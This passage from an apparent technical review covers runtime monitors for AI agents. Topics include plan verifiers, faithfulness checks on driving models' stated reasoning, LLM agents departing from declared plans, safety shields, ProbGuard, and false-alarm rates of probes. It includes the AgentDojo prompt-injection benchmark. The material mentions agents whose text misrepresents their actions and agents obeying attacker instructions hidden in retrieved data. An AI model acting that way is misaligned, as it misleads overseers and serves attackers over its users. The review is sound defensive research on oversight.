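The paper's abstract reports a 9.17% improvement in success and 74% fewer calls, both compared with planning after every 16 actions. The improvement is 9.17 percentage points, or about 14% in relative terms. The verifier doesn't explain the saving in calls, because the robot that always carried out 64 actions made even fewer. Compared with that robot, the verifier raised success by 13.33 percentage points and added 0.22 calls per task.

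Success rates improved on all six tasks, but the samples were probably small. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per task. If there were 20, the robot with the verifier succeeded 16 more times in 120 trials than the fixed 64-action robot. The verifier's gain over the same baseline was much smaller across 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, where the success rates were 88.2% and 87.4%.

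Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler alarm that triggered replanning whenever the imagined and real images differed too much in latent space. Success in the randomised scenes fell to 85.4%, which was worse than with no alarm. They argue that many visible differences are harmless, while a slight change in how the robot holds an object can make the next action fail. Action-state consistency compares images in a similar way, so this result is a reason not to use it as an alarm on its own.

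The imagined future seems to help the verifier. On the five hardest simulated tasks, the success rate was 76.4% with the full verifier, 71.6% when its input lacked the imagined images, 72.4% when its input lacked the camera image, and 74.0% with no verifier. Each condition had 500 episodes, so chance could account for part of these differences.

Wang and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy by matching runs that used it with runs that started from the same conditions but always carried out 64 actions. The run without the verifier failed 77.8% of the time when the verifier had called for a new plan in the matching run, and 31.6% of the time when it had approved the plan. The verifier's AUROC for the final outcome was 0.786. This figure may understate how well the verifier judges the next few actions, since a robot can carry those out correctly and fail later for another reason. But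 a robot that fails almost a third of the time after an approval needs other safeguards, even if nobody has tampered with the imagined images.

### Cars that explain their next move

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs actions. Some write out their reasoning first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines driving models that describe the scene, justify a move, name a manoeuvre such as "turn right" and then output a trajectory for the car.

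They call the reasoning faithful if editing it changes the trajectory to match. Suppose the model has written "lane keeping" and an engineer replaces this with "turn right". If the reasoning is faithful, the new trajectory turns right. If the car keeps to its lane anyway, the camera image must have influenced the trajectory by a route that bypasses the text. Bush and colleagues used the same logic when they edited the arrows in DRC.

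The formal version is stricter, requiring a chain from image to description to justification to manoeuvre to trajectory in which each step depends only on the one before. If this is taken literally, a car that looks at the road to decide how sharply to turn can't satisfy it, because the words "turn right" don't specify the shape of the junction. A monitor could probably rely on a weaker condition, in which the text determines the manoeuvre and the image supplies the details.

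Foutter and colleagues considered it impractical to train a model on such interventions, so they used five consistency checks instead:

- The description matches the camera image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre.
- The trajectory fits the justification.

The overall score is the product of five checks, each scored 1 or 0, so one inconsistency makes it 0. The paper proves that a faithful model always scores 1 if the judge makes no mistakes. If each step follows from the previous one, the finished record can't contain a contradiction.

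Failing any of the five checks proves that the reasoning is unfaithful, but a model with unfaithful reasoning can still pass them all. For example, a model might brake whenever it detects brake lights, and separately output text saying that the car ahead is stopping and that it should slow down. It would pass every check, but if an engineer replaced the text with "keep speed", the car would still brake.

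Even these checks were hard to pass. Foutter and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. A model that had only imitated demonstrations passed all five checks in 27.7% of cases. Further training to reduce the error in its trajectories raised the pass rate to 43.4%. Also rewarding consistency, using a critic named Pinocchio, raised it to 61.4%, with a trajectory error about 4% higher than with training on trajectories alone.

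In all three versions, the stated manoeuvre followed from the justification at least 95% of the time, but the trajectory fitted the justification in 43.2% of cases after imitation, 59.1% after training on trajectory error and 71.1% after training with Pinocchio. A monitor that read only the text would have missed most of the inconsistencies. Some of Pinocchio's gain may reflect Gemini's own standards, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the result. In a sample of 100 records, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of verdicts, depending on the check.

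In a further test, the researchers edited hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's text was a proper response in 18.2% of scenes and its trajectory in 31.8%, but the two gave matching responses in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, which comes to five scenes instead of three. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on trajectory error wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. The researchers judged planned trajectories in all these tests and never let the models drive, so they don't know how often a mismatch would have led to a collision.

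### Language agents that list their steps

Language-model agents often write a numbered plan before they start work. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared such plans with what the agents did next. One of their test environments was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. Each of three language models wrote a plan and then chose actions one at a time, with the plan included in its instructions but no code requiring the model to follow it.

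A program scored each run by matching the planned steps with the actions. It counted the plan as maintained only if it could match every step that called for an action, in the planned order. Extra actions in between were allowed, so an agent could search a second countertop for the mug without penalty. The three models maintained 21.5–27.4% of their ALFWorld plans overall, and the share fell steeply with length:

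| Steps in the plan | Plans maintained |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | 36.5–49.6% |
| 6–7 | 4.8–21.4% |
| 8–10 | 0–1.2% |
| More than 10 | 0% |

Some decline on longer plans is inevitable, because one missed step fails the whole plan. Qwen3.6 followed 36.5% of plans of 4–5 steps in full, which implies a probability of about 0.80 per step if every step is equally likely to be followed. At that probability, it would have followed about 23% of plans of 6–7 steps, but it followed only 9.5%. Gemma 4's rate also fell much further than this calculation predicts, while DeepSeek-V4's was close to the prediction. Longer plans probably also involve harder tasks. The samples of plans with more than ten steps were small for two of the three models.

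The program's individual verdicts are also debatable. Two people who scored 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed 71% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa with each of them was about the same. People evidently find it hard to decide whether an agent has kept to a plan, so the percentages are rough.

Oota and colleagues then wrote code that enforces the plans by passing steps to the model in the planned order. Because the code fixes the order, they instead measured completion, the share of planned steps the agent finished within its limit of 24 actions. Agents with a fixed plan of about six steps completed 86–93% of the steps but finished the entire plan in only 54–73% of tasks. Plans that the code divided into subgoals had 10–13 steps, and agents finished those plans in 30–41% of tasks. Agents that could revise the rest of the plan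 after each step completed every step but solved only 55–66% of the tasks.

Enforcing the plan also made agents more successful. For DeepSeek-V4, success on ALFWorld rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with the best enforcing method. That method tries up to four plans and keeps the best result, but it resets the environment before each plan, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. The method with subgoals reached 84% without resets.

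Code of this kind gives a written plan some of the reliability of MuZero's visit counts. A monitor can check the next step before the model starts on it, because the model will receive only that step. If a plan of eight or more steps is only part of the prompt, the monitor can infer very little from it about what the agent will eventually do.

Departing from a plan is not necessarily a bad sign, since the plan may be wrong. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of coding agents that people had given either a plan or no plan. A standard plan helped the agents fix more software problems, and regular reminders of the plan reduced violations, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Poor plans are also hard to recognise in advance. When Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of the ALFWorld plans, the ratings barely correlated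 with success (at most 0.18).

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation framework that scores the quality of a plan separately from the agent's adherence to it. This distinguishes an agent that follows a bad plan from one that abandons a good plan. But the researchers could use these two scores on only one of their three sets of agent records, because the other two contained no high-level plans. In those two sets, they had to judge the agents by their actions.

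## Can lookahead stop an unsafe action before it is taken?

A warning is useful only if something acts on it in time. A shield is a module that checks each action just before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces the action if it is unsafe. The shield looks ahead using a model of the environment, which need not be the agent's own. An engineer can therefore shield a network like DRC without using a probe or knowing whether the network plans.

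### The states from which harm is still avoidable

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts an idea from software verification to agents that learn. An engineer writes an exact rule about what must never happen, called a safety property, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action, called an abstraction. The abstraction can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every relevant response that could occur.

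A program then treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment responds in whichever way is worst for the agent. The program computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W. For a car driving towards a cliff, the winning region ends at the last point where braking would still stop the car before the edge.

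The paper's worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1–2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to six litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though 94 litres is still within the tank's capacity. Between the limits, the agent is free to learn when filling the tank uses the least energy.

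Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. A shield after the agent works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

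In Sokoban, a simple shield can enforce the rule that no box may enter a corner without a target. The character can always stand still, so the shield only has to block the final push. But this shield would let the agent push a box against a wall from which it can never reach a target. A broader rule, that the level must remain solvable, would prevent that mistake too. However, a program can compute that rule's winning region only by working out which positions are solvable, which means solving the puzzle. Shields of this kind only prevent harm, so an agent that never moves satisfies both rules.

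Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could turn it into a violation. Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If water flows into the tank faster than the abstraction allows, say at 3 litres a second, the shield's calculations no longer apply and the tank may overflow.

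The shield also has to stay in place after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with and without shields. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most of the experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without one. An agent whose unsafe moves are always blocked has little chance to learn that they are bad, and giving it a negative reward for each blocked move did not solve the problem.

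### Allowing a small risk

When chance plays a part, a classical shield blocks every action that could lead to unavoidable harm with any probability, however small, and that may be nearly every action. A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

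The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve over the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield blocks an action whose risk exceeds a threshold δ. An example in the paper uses a horizon h of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05.

Suppose the Sokoban warehouse has a slippery floor. After a certain push, the box stops where it should 90% of the time, and the agent can then avoid all harm. The other 10% of the time, the box slides to a square where it gets stuck in 30% of cases, even with the best play. The risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the push.

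This number describes what would happen if the agent made this one move and then behaved as safely as possible, so it will usually understate the danger from an ordinary agent. Because a shield assumes safe behaviour after the move instead of forecasting what the agent will do, it needs no information about the agent's intentions, whereas the predictors of Chung and colleagues needed the agent's plan, its activations or a simulation of its policy. The assumption does no harm with a classical shield and a correct model, because the shield can enforce safe behaviour later. A probabilistic shield, however, permits a little risk at each move, and the total can become large.

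If an agent takes a 1% risk at every step for 100 steps, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The total could be much lower if the risks are linked, for example if one level in a hundred is dangerous throughout. To keep the total below 5% however the risks are related, an engineer would have to limit the risk at each step to 0.05/100, or 0.0005.

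*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the probability of harm over a whole episode within a limit and never interfere with an agent that already stays within it. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with actions and chance. In the paper's counterexample, a coin toss sends the agent into a left-hand or a right-hand room, each offering one harmless action and one that always causes harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. An agent that would act harmfully in only one room, whichever room it is, causes harm half the time, which is within the limit. An agent that would act harmfully in both rooms always causes harm.

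The limit applies to everything the agent might have done, but when the agent chooses the harmful action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. If the shield allows the harmful action in both rooms, it lets through the agent that always causes harm. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

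Heck and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic shields, which evaluate each state separately, don't guarantee any limit on the risk of an episode. They propose shields that take the episode's history into account. One version assumes the best about situations the agent hasn't met and keeps a running total of the risk so far. When the total passes the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In their experiments this shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A version that assumes the worst does guarantee the limit, but in practice it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. Shields built up gradually from recorded histories also guaranteed the limit and allowed considerably more actions, although a permissive one may require a very large number of histories.

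### Looking ahead from the current state only

An engineer can compute the risk of every action in every state in advance, but the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. Könighofer and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing risks while the agent runs, and only for states it is about to reach.

The method relies on the fact that many agents don't need to make a decision at every step. A service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. While it drives, the shield computes where the robot and any other moving agents could be by then, and the risk of each route the robot might take next. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too dangerous. It therefore evaluates a whole stretch of behaviour at once, called an option in reinforcement learning. The threshold for blocking a route is relative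 to the safest choice available, so at least one route always remains open.

The calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait for the result. The horizon can also be too short. A shield that checks only five steps ahead may let an agent enter a state where harm is unavoidable but six steps away. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between two successive decisions, but how much longer depends on the environment.

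Model predictive shielding, an earlier method that Könighofer and colleagues describe, instead simulates the result of each action before it is taken and checks whether a known safe policy could recover. The policy must be able to bring the system, within k steps, to a state where it can remain safe. If it can, the agent may go ahead. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. The shield has to predict only its own safe policy, which is usually much simpler than the agent. But it interferes more, since it rejects an action whenever this policy can't recover, even if another could.

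Most shields intervene at the last possible moment. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) explain in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may then oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there without finishing its task. Dyna-Q is a simple algorithm that learns from both real and simulated steps. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, the shield simulates many nearby moves, replacing every unsafe one with a safe one, and updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values. The agent then uses these values to choose its action, so it can start a detour several steps before the shield would have had to stop it.

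In grid worlds, a short horizon was often enough for the agent to find the best safe path, and the method needed no further training to handle changes such as a shifted obstacle. The simulation used to find a good detour can rely on an imperfect learned model, because a separate check must approve every real move. That check uses a model of all possible transitions and a backup controller that is known to be safe. Jin and colleagues assume that the engineer already has both. The safety guarantee holds only if the model used in the check is correct. Errors in the learned model may lead the agent to take a poor route, but not an unsafe one.

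### How accurate the model has to be

A short calculation shows how quickly a small error can undermine a shield. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within a total variation distance ε of the true ones. By the definition of this distance, the model is then wrong by at most ε about the probability of any event one step ahead. Now take the true environment and replace it with the model one step at a time, first for step 1, then for step 2, and so on up to step h. Each replacement changes the probability of harm by at most ε, so

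|estimated risk − true risk| ≤ hε

With ε = 0.01 and h = 10, the estimate may be wrong by 0.1. Even if the shield computes a risk of zero, the true risk could be 0.1, so an engineer could not certify a limit of 0.05. If the shield's estimate were 0.02, she would need a model with ε no greater than 0.003 to certify that limit.

This bound describes the worst case, in which every error lowers the estimated risk. Real errors may cancel out or concern things that don't matter for safety. But an engineer shouldn't count on that, because a shield has to evaluate actions that a competent agent rarely takes, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was least accurate for such actions. An agent that trains behind a shield may also come to favour actions whose risk the model underestimates.

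A longer horizon catches more dead ends but makes the error bound worse. If the car near the cliff is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs four seconds to stop. With a model that advances in steps of a tenth of a second, the shield has to look 40 steps ahead, and an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 0.4.

Learning a model this accurate from data takes a long time. Suppose an action has only two possible outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, an engineer needs about 18,000 observations of that action in the same state to estimate the probability of each outcome to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For a dangerous action, many of those observations could be accidents.

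*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is updated while the agent learns. The method assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. The system counts the transitions it observes, uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield as the ranges narrow. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. A robust shield may block so much at first that the agent never collects the data needed to relax the shield. An optimistic shield avoids this problem by allowing some actions before their risk is well known.

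Robots that work from camera images have no list of states to count. Latent-space safety filters, such as the one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn an approximate winning region. In its simplest form, the filter takes the margin ℓ(z) from its failure classifier, which is negative for a failed state, and learns a function

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach )

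where z′ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state. V(z) is thus the smallest margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on, and a negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. The filter overrides an action when V would fall too low. This replaces an exact calculation with a trained network, and it inherits any gaps in the latent state, such as the missing temperature in the hotplate experiment of Kim and colleagues.

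Jin and colleagues also describe shields that estimate risk by running the agent's current policy forward in a learned latent model. A refined version of this method reduced violations and improved scores on five Atari games. Like the simulations Chung and colleagues used to predict DRC's behaviour, this method requires a monitor that can run the agent's policy.

### Programs as world models

If people can write down the rules of an environment, a program can serve as its world model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs from plain-English rules for three small simulated worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a hospital queue. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors and met certain declared conditions. For comparison, they also had the same language model predict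 each next state directly.

Schwoebel and colleagues ran eight sequences of 20 actions in each world. The programs predicted every state correctly in all 24 runs. The language model made at least one mistake in every run, with the first coming on average after 1.4 steps in the backlog world, 2.0 in the hospital and 11.2 in the orchard. On a separate test in the backlog world, it had mispredicted 60% of single steps. At that rate, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake passes 90% by the third step. A planner or a shield that relied on these predictions would soon be evaluating states that could never occur. The researchers report that agents planned better with the verified program than with a model that made up its predictions.

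In another test, they built a simple program that memorised 10,000 observed transitions and predicted each new case from the most similar one. It predicted all eight ordinary runs perfectly, but was right only 30% of the time on a set of cases chosen to exercise every branch of the rules. A shield with this model would appear faultless in normal operation and fail in the unusual states where the agent needs protection. Engineers should therefore test a shield's model on deliberately selected rare branches as well as on recorded behaviour.

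"Verified" also means less here than in the work on shields. The checks confirm that a program runs and satisfies the declared conditions, but not that it matches the world. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weaker language model to write the programs, every program passed the checks, but none was fully correct. When the language model had to infer the rules from observed transitions instead of reading them, its programs got only 43% of the test cases right, and larger models did no better. The perfect scores were achieved in small worlds without images or chance, and they depended on somebody stating the rules correctly.

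### ProbGuard and language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics from a language-model agent's past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to break a safety rule later in a run. It relies on past runs because nobody can write down the rules by which such an agent behaves. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

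To set up ProbGuard, an engineer chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In the paper's example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from a state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of about 17%. Together, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard uses this model to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

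A shield computes the lowest risk that any agent could achieve from a given state, whereas ProbGuard estimates risk from how this agent usually behaves. ProbGuard therefore needs neither a plan nor activations. But it estimates the risk of the current state rather than of a proposed action, so it can't show which of two next steps is safer. Its counts may also stop being valid once an intervention changes how the agent behaves. If the robot's behaviour depends on a fact the engineer left out, such as an instruction it received five steps ago, the estimate will be wrong however many runs she records.

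Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses in simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
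| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

According to the paper's abstract, the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%. It also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four fifths, a loss of about 1.3 completed tasks for every unsafe run avoided. Halting randomly chosen runs at the start would lose about 1.5, so by this measure the strictest setting is only a little better than chance. The loss falls to about 0.95 with a threshold of 0.5, and to about 0.44 with warnings. Warnings evidently work better than stopping for this agent because it can often find another way to do the task. However, 14% of runs were still unsafe with warnings, since the agent can ignore them.

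ProbGuard learned its model of each household task from only 30 runs. According to the paper's analysis, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the learned probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues present the 30-run models as a practical test and do not claim to have certified them.

They also tried ProbGuard on Apollo, an autonomous driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that combines neural networks with hand-written code. In a simulator, they used seven scenarios in which the car breaks a traffic law or crashes, and measured how long before the violation ProbGuard first raised an alarm. They took the false positive rate from separate safe runs:

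| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median | Longest warning | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

ProbGuard's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the threshold that flagged every safe run. The only threshold without false alarms triggers a warning when the estimated probability of a violation exceeds 70%. At that threshold, ProbGuard gave less than a second's warning in three of the seven scenarios, including 0.34 seconds before a crash during a left turn. A single check takes about 0.1 seconds. The driving results cover only the warnings, so they don't show how many violations the car would have avoided by responding.

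### Checking a car's planned path

Shields suit self-driving cars because most of these cars plan a path a few seconds ahead, and a separate program can check that path against the laws of motion. The best-known rules for such a check are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Under these rules, the program checks, without estimating probabilities, whether the car could still avoid a collision if other road users did the worst that one can reasonably expect of them.

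For a car following another in the same lane, the rule sets a minimum gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

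With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 (all in metres per second squared), the minimum gap is about 29 metres. A checker would reject a planned path that brings the car closer than this, and if the gap is already too small, the car has to brake. As in the water tank, the rule keeps the car where a safe response still exists, so the check works however the planner chose the path, even if the planner is a neural network.

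The answer again depends on the model. If the engineers assume the front car can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the minimum gap shrinks to 21 metres. A car that keeps this distance may hit a front car that brakes harder. More cautious assumptions lead to larger gaps, which other drivers will use to cut in. The formula also works only if the sensors have detected the car ahead and measured its speed.

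### What happens after the veto

Blocking an action is safe only if the shield can replace it with a better one. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose whether the replacement is a fixed action (such as braking or doing nothing), the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent ranks highest. The last option changes the agent's behaviour least. If no action meets the risk threshold, a shield that supplies the list of permitted actions in advance permits the least dangerous ones. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues also allow actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. The shield can then no longer keep risk within the threshold and can only reduce the damage.

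Doing nothing is always safe in Sokoban because the boxes stay where they are, but it would be the wrong response when a water tank is running dry or a robot's pan of wax is overheating. ProbGuard's stop setting has the same weakness. If it halts a household robot that has just left the kitchen with the stove on, the robot can't go back to turn it off.

A fallback controller therefore has to handle whatever state the agent has reached, and engineers have to verify it for those states in advance. The model behind the shield should include the time the controller needs to take over and finish its manoeuvre. Ideally the controller also has its own sensors, since running a second program on the same image won't make a car brake for a pedestrian its camera missed. Even a correct fallback may not prevent every accident. A car that brakes as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires can still be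 hit by a driver who was following too closely, although that driver is at fault under its rules.

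## How many false alarms does an accurate monitor raise?

The agent loses some of its work when an operator halts a harmless run or a shield replaces a harmless action. How often this happens depends on more than the accuracy of the monitor's score. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that operators deploy an alarm policy, which combines a score with a threshold, a unit for counting alarms (a move, an episode or a user's request) and a response. Two operators can therefore use the same probe and get very different numbers of false alarms.

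### A good ranking can hide a useless alarm

Suppose a monitor scores 100 safe Sokoban levels and some bad ones, in which a box gets stuck. Eight of the safe levels score higher than every bad level, and the other 92 score lower than every bad level. A random bad level outscores a random safe one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms in only 5% of safe levels has to set the threshold among the top eight scores, above every bad level, so the monitor catches none of the bad levels.

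A monitor can also have a high AUROC for a trivial reason. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms whose 262 failed runs all timed out at step 220. A score that only counted elapsed time had an AUROC of 1.000 because every failed run was longer than every successful one, but such a score is no help while the robot is still working. The AUROC of one real monitor, which counted the steps since the arm last moved, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers scored only the early part of each run.

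Rare failures make matters worse. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that an alarm is real:

P(failure | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of episodes that fail, TPR the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and FPR the false positive rate. If a Sokoban agent fails 3% of levels, and the monitor catches 80% of these failures with a false positive rate of 5%, about one alarm in three is real. If the agent fails 0.1% of levels, about one alarm in 63 is real.

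### False alarms add up over an episode

A 5% false positive rate sounds low, but it matters whether it applies to an episode or to a single check. False alarms from single checks add up in the same way as the small risks that a probabilistic shield allows. With n independent checks in a safe episode, each with a false positive rate p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

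With p = 5%, this grows quickly:

| Checks per episode | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Successive checks are rarely independent. If an odd but harmless arrangement of boxes sets off the monitor, it will probably do so again on the next move, so the false alarms will bunch together in a few episodes. Gao notes that without assuming independence, we know only that the rate per episode lies between p and np. For 20 checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 100%, so an engineer has to measure the rate on whole episodes.

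An engineer could also divide a 5% false-alarm budget across 20 checks, as with a shield's risk limit, but a threshold strict enough for 0.25% per check may miss many failures. More often, engineers take the highest score in each safe episode and set the threshold from those scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this method simple but conservative.

 

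The peak method must set its threshold above the highest harmless peak, even if scores normally rise at that stage of the task, so Liu and colleagues let the thresholds of their ReAP monitor vary during a run. False alarms can also add up across scores. ReAP raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its own threshold, so if each had a false positive rate of 5%, the combined rate could be as high as 10%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds, and limits the probability of any false alarm in the whole episode.

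### How many safe episodes it takes to set a threshold

Suppose the engineer records the peak scores of m safe episodes and sets the threshold at the highest of them. This threshold is too low if more than a share α of all safe episodes would exceed it. She makes that mistake only if all m of her episodes happen to come from the remaining share, which is smaller than 1 − α. The probability of this is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it below a small number δ, she needs

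m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the result is 58.4, so she needs 59 independent safe episodes. A 10% false alarm budget requires 29, and a 1% budget requires 299. With more episodes than the minimum, she can use a lower threshold and catch more failures. With 100 safe cases, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% budget and at the fifth-highest for the 10% budget.

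Testing on 59 safe episodes doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, because the calculation includes none. For the limit to hold, the episodes must be independent, so 59 moves from one level won't do, and future episodes must come from the same population. Even then, the limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over that population, and the rate may be much higher for one kind of task.

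Many robotics researchers use fewer episodes and accept a weaker guarantee. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) set each threshold at the highest peak from 19 successful runs. This limits the false alarm rate to 5% on average over all the sets of 19 runs they might have collected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that such guarantees may not hold for the particular set an engineer has. With 19 runs, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% can be as high as 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. In the surgical study, the monitor using the camera on the robot's wrist raised false alarms in only 2 of 80 successful runs and detected 306 of 320 failures.

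Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often such a target is met in practice by calibrating a probe on a robot policy in 14 runs. A standard method always supplied a threshold, but met its false alarm target in only 57–71% of the runs, even on familiar tasks. Their own method sets joint targets for false alarms and for failures caught in time. It met both whenever it supplied a threshold. In 4–7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, it supplied none because the data could not support one, which is better for an engineer to know before deployment.

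### Four audits of probes on language models

Gao applied this reasoning to four datasets. The table gives results for a monitor that combines a probe with a predictor based on the visible text. Each pair of percentages lists the share of positive cases caught, then the false alarm rate.

| Dataset | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
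| LASR | whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey an attacker | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail at its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent retrieves. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after the agent receives the tampered data and before it responds. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as caught if any unsafe run triggered an alarm, and as a false alarm if any safe run did.

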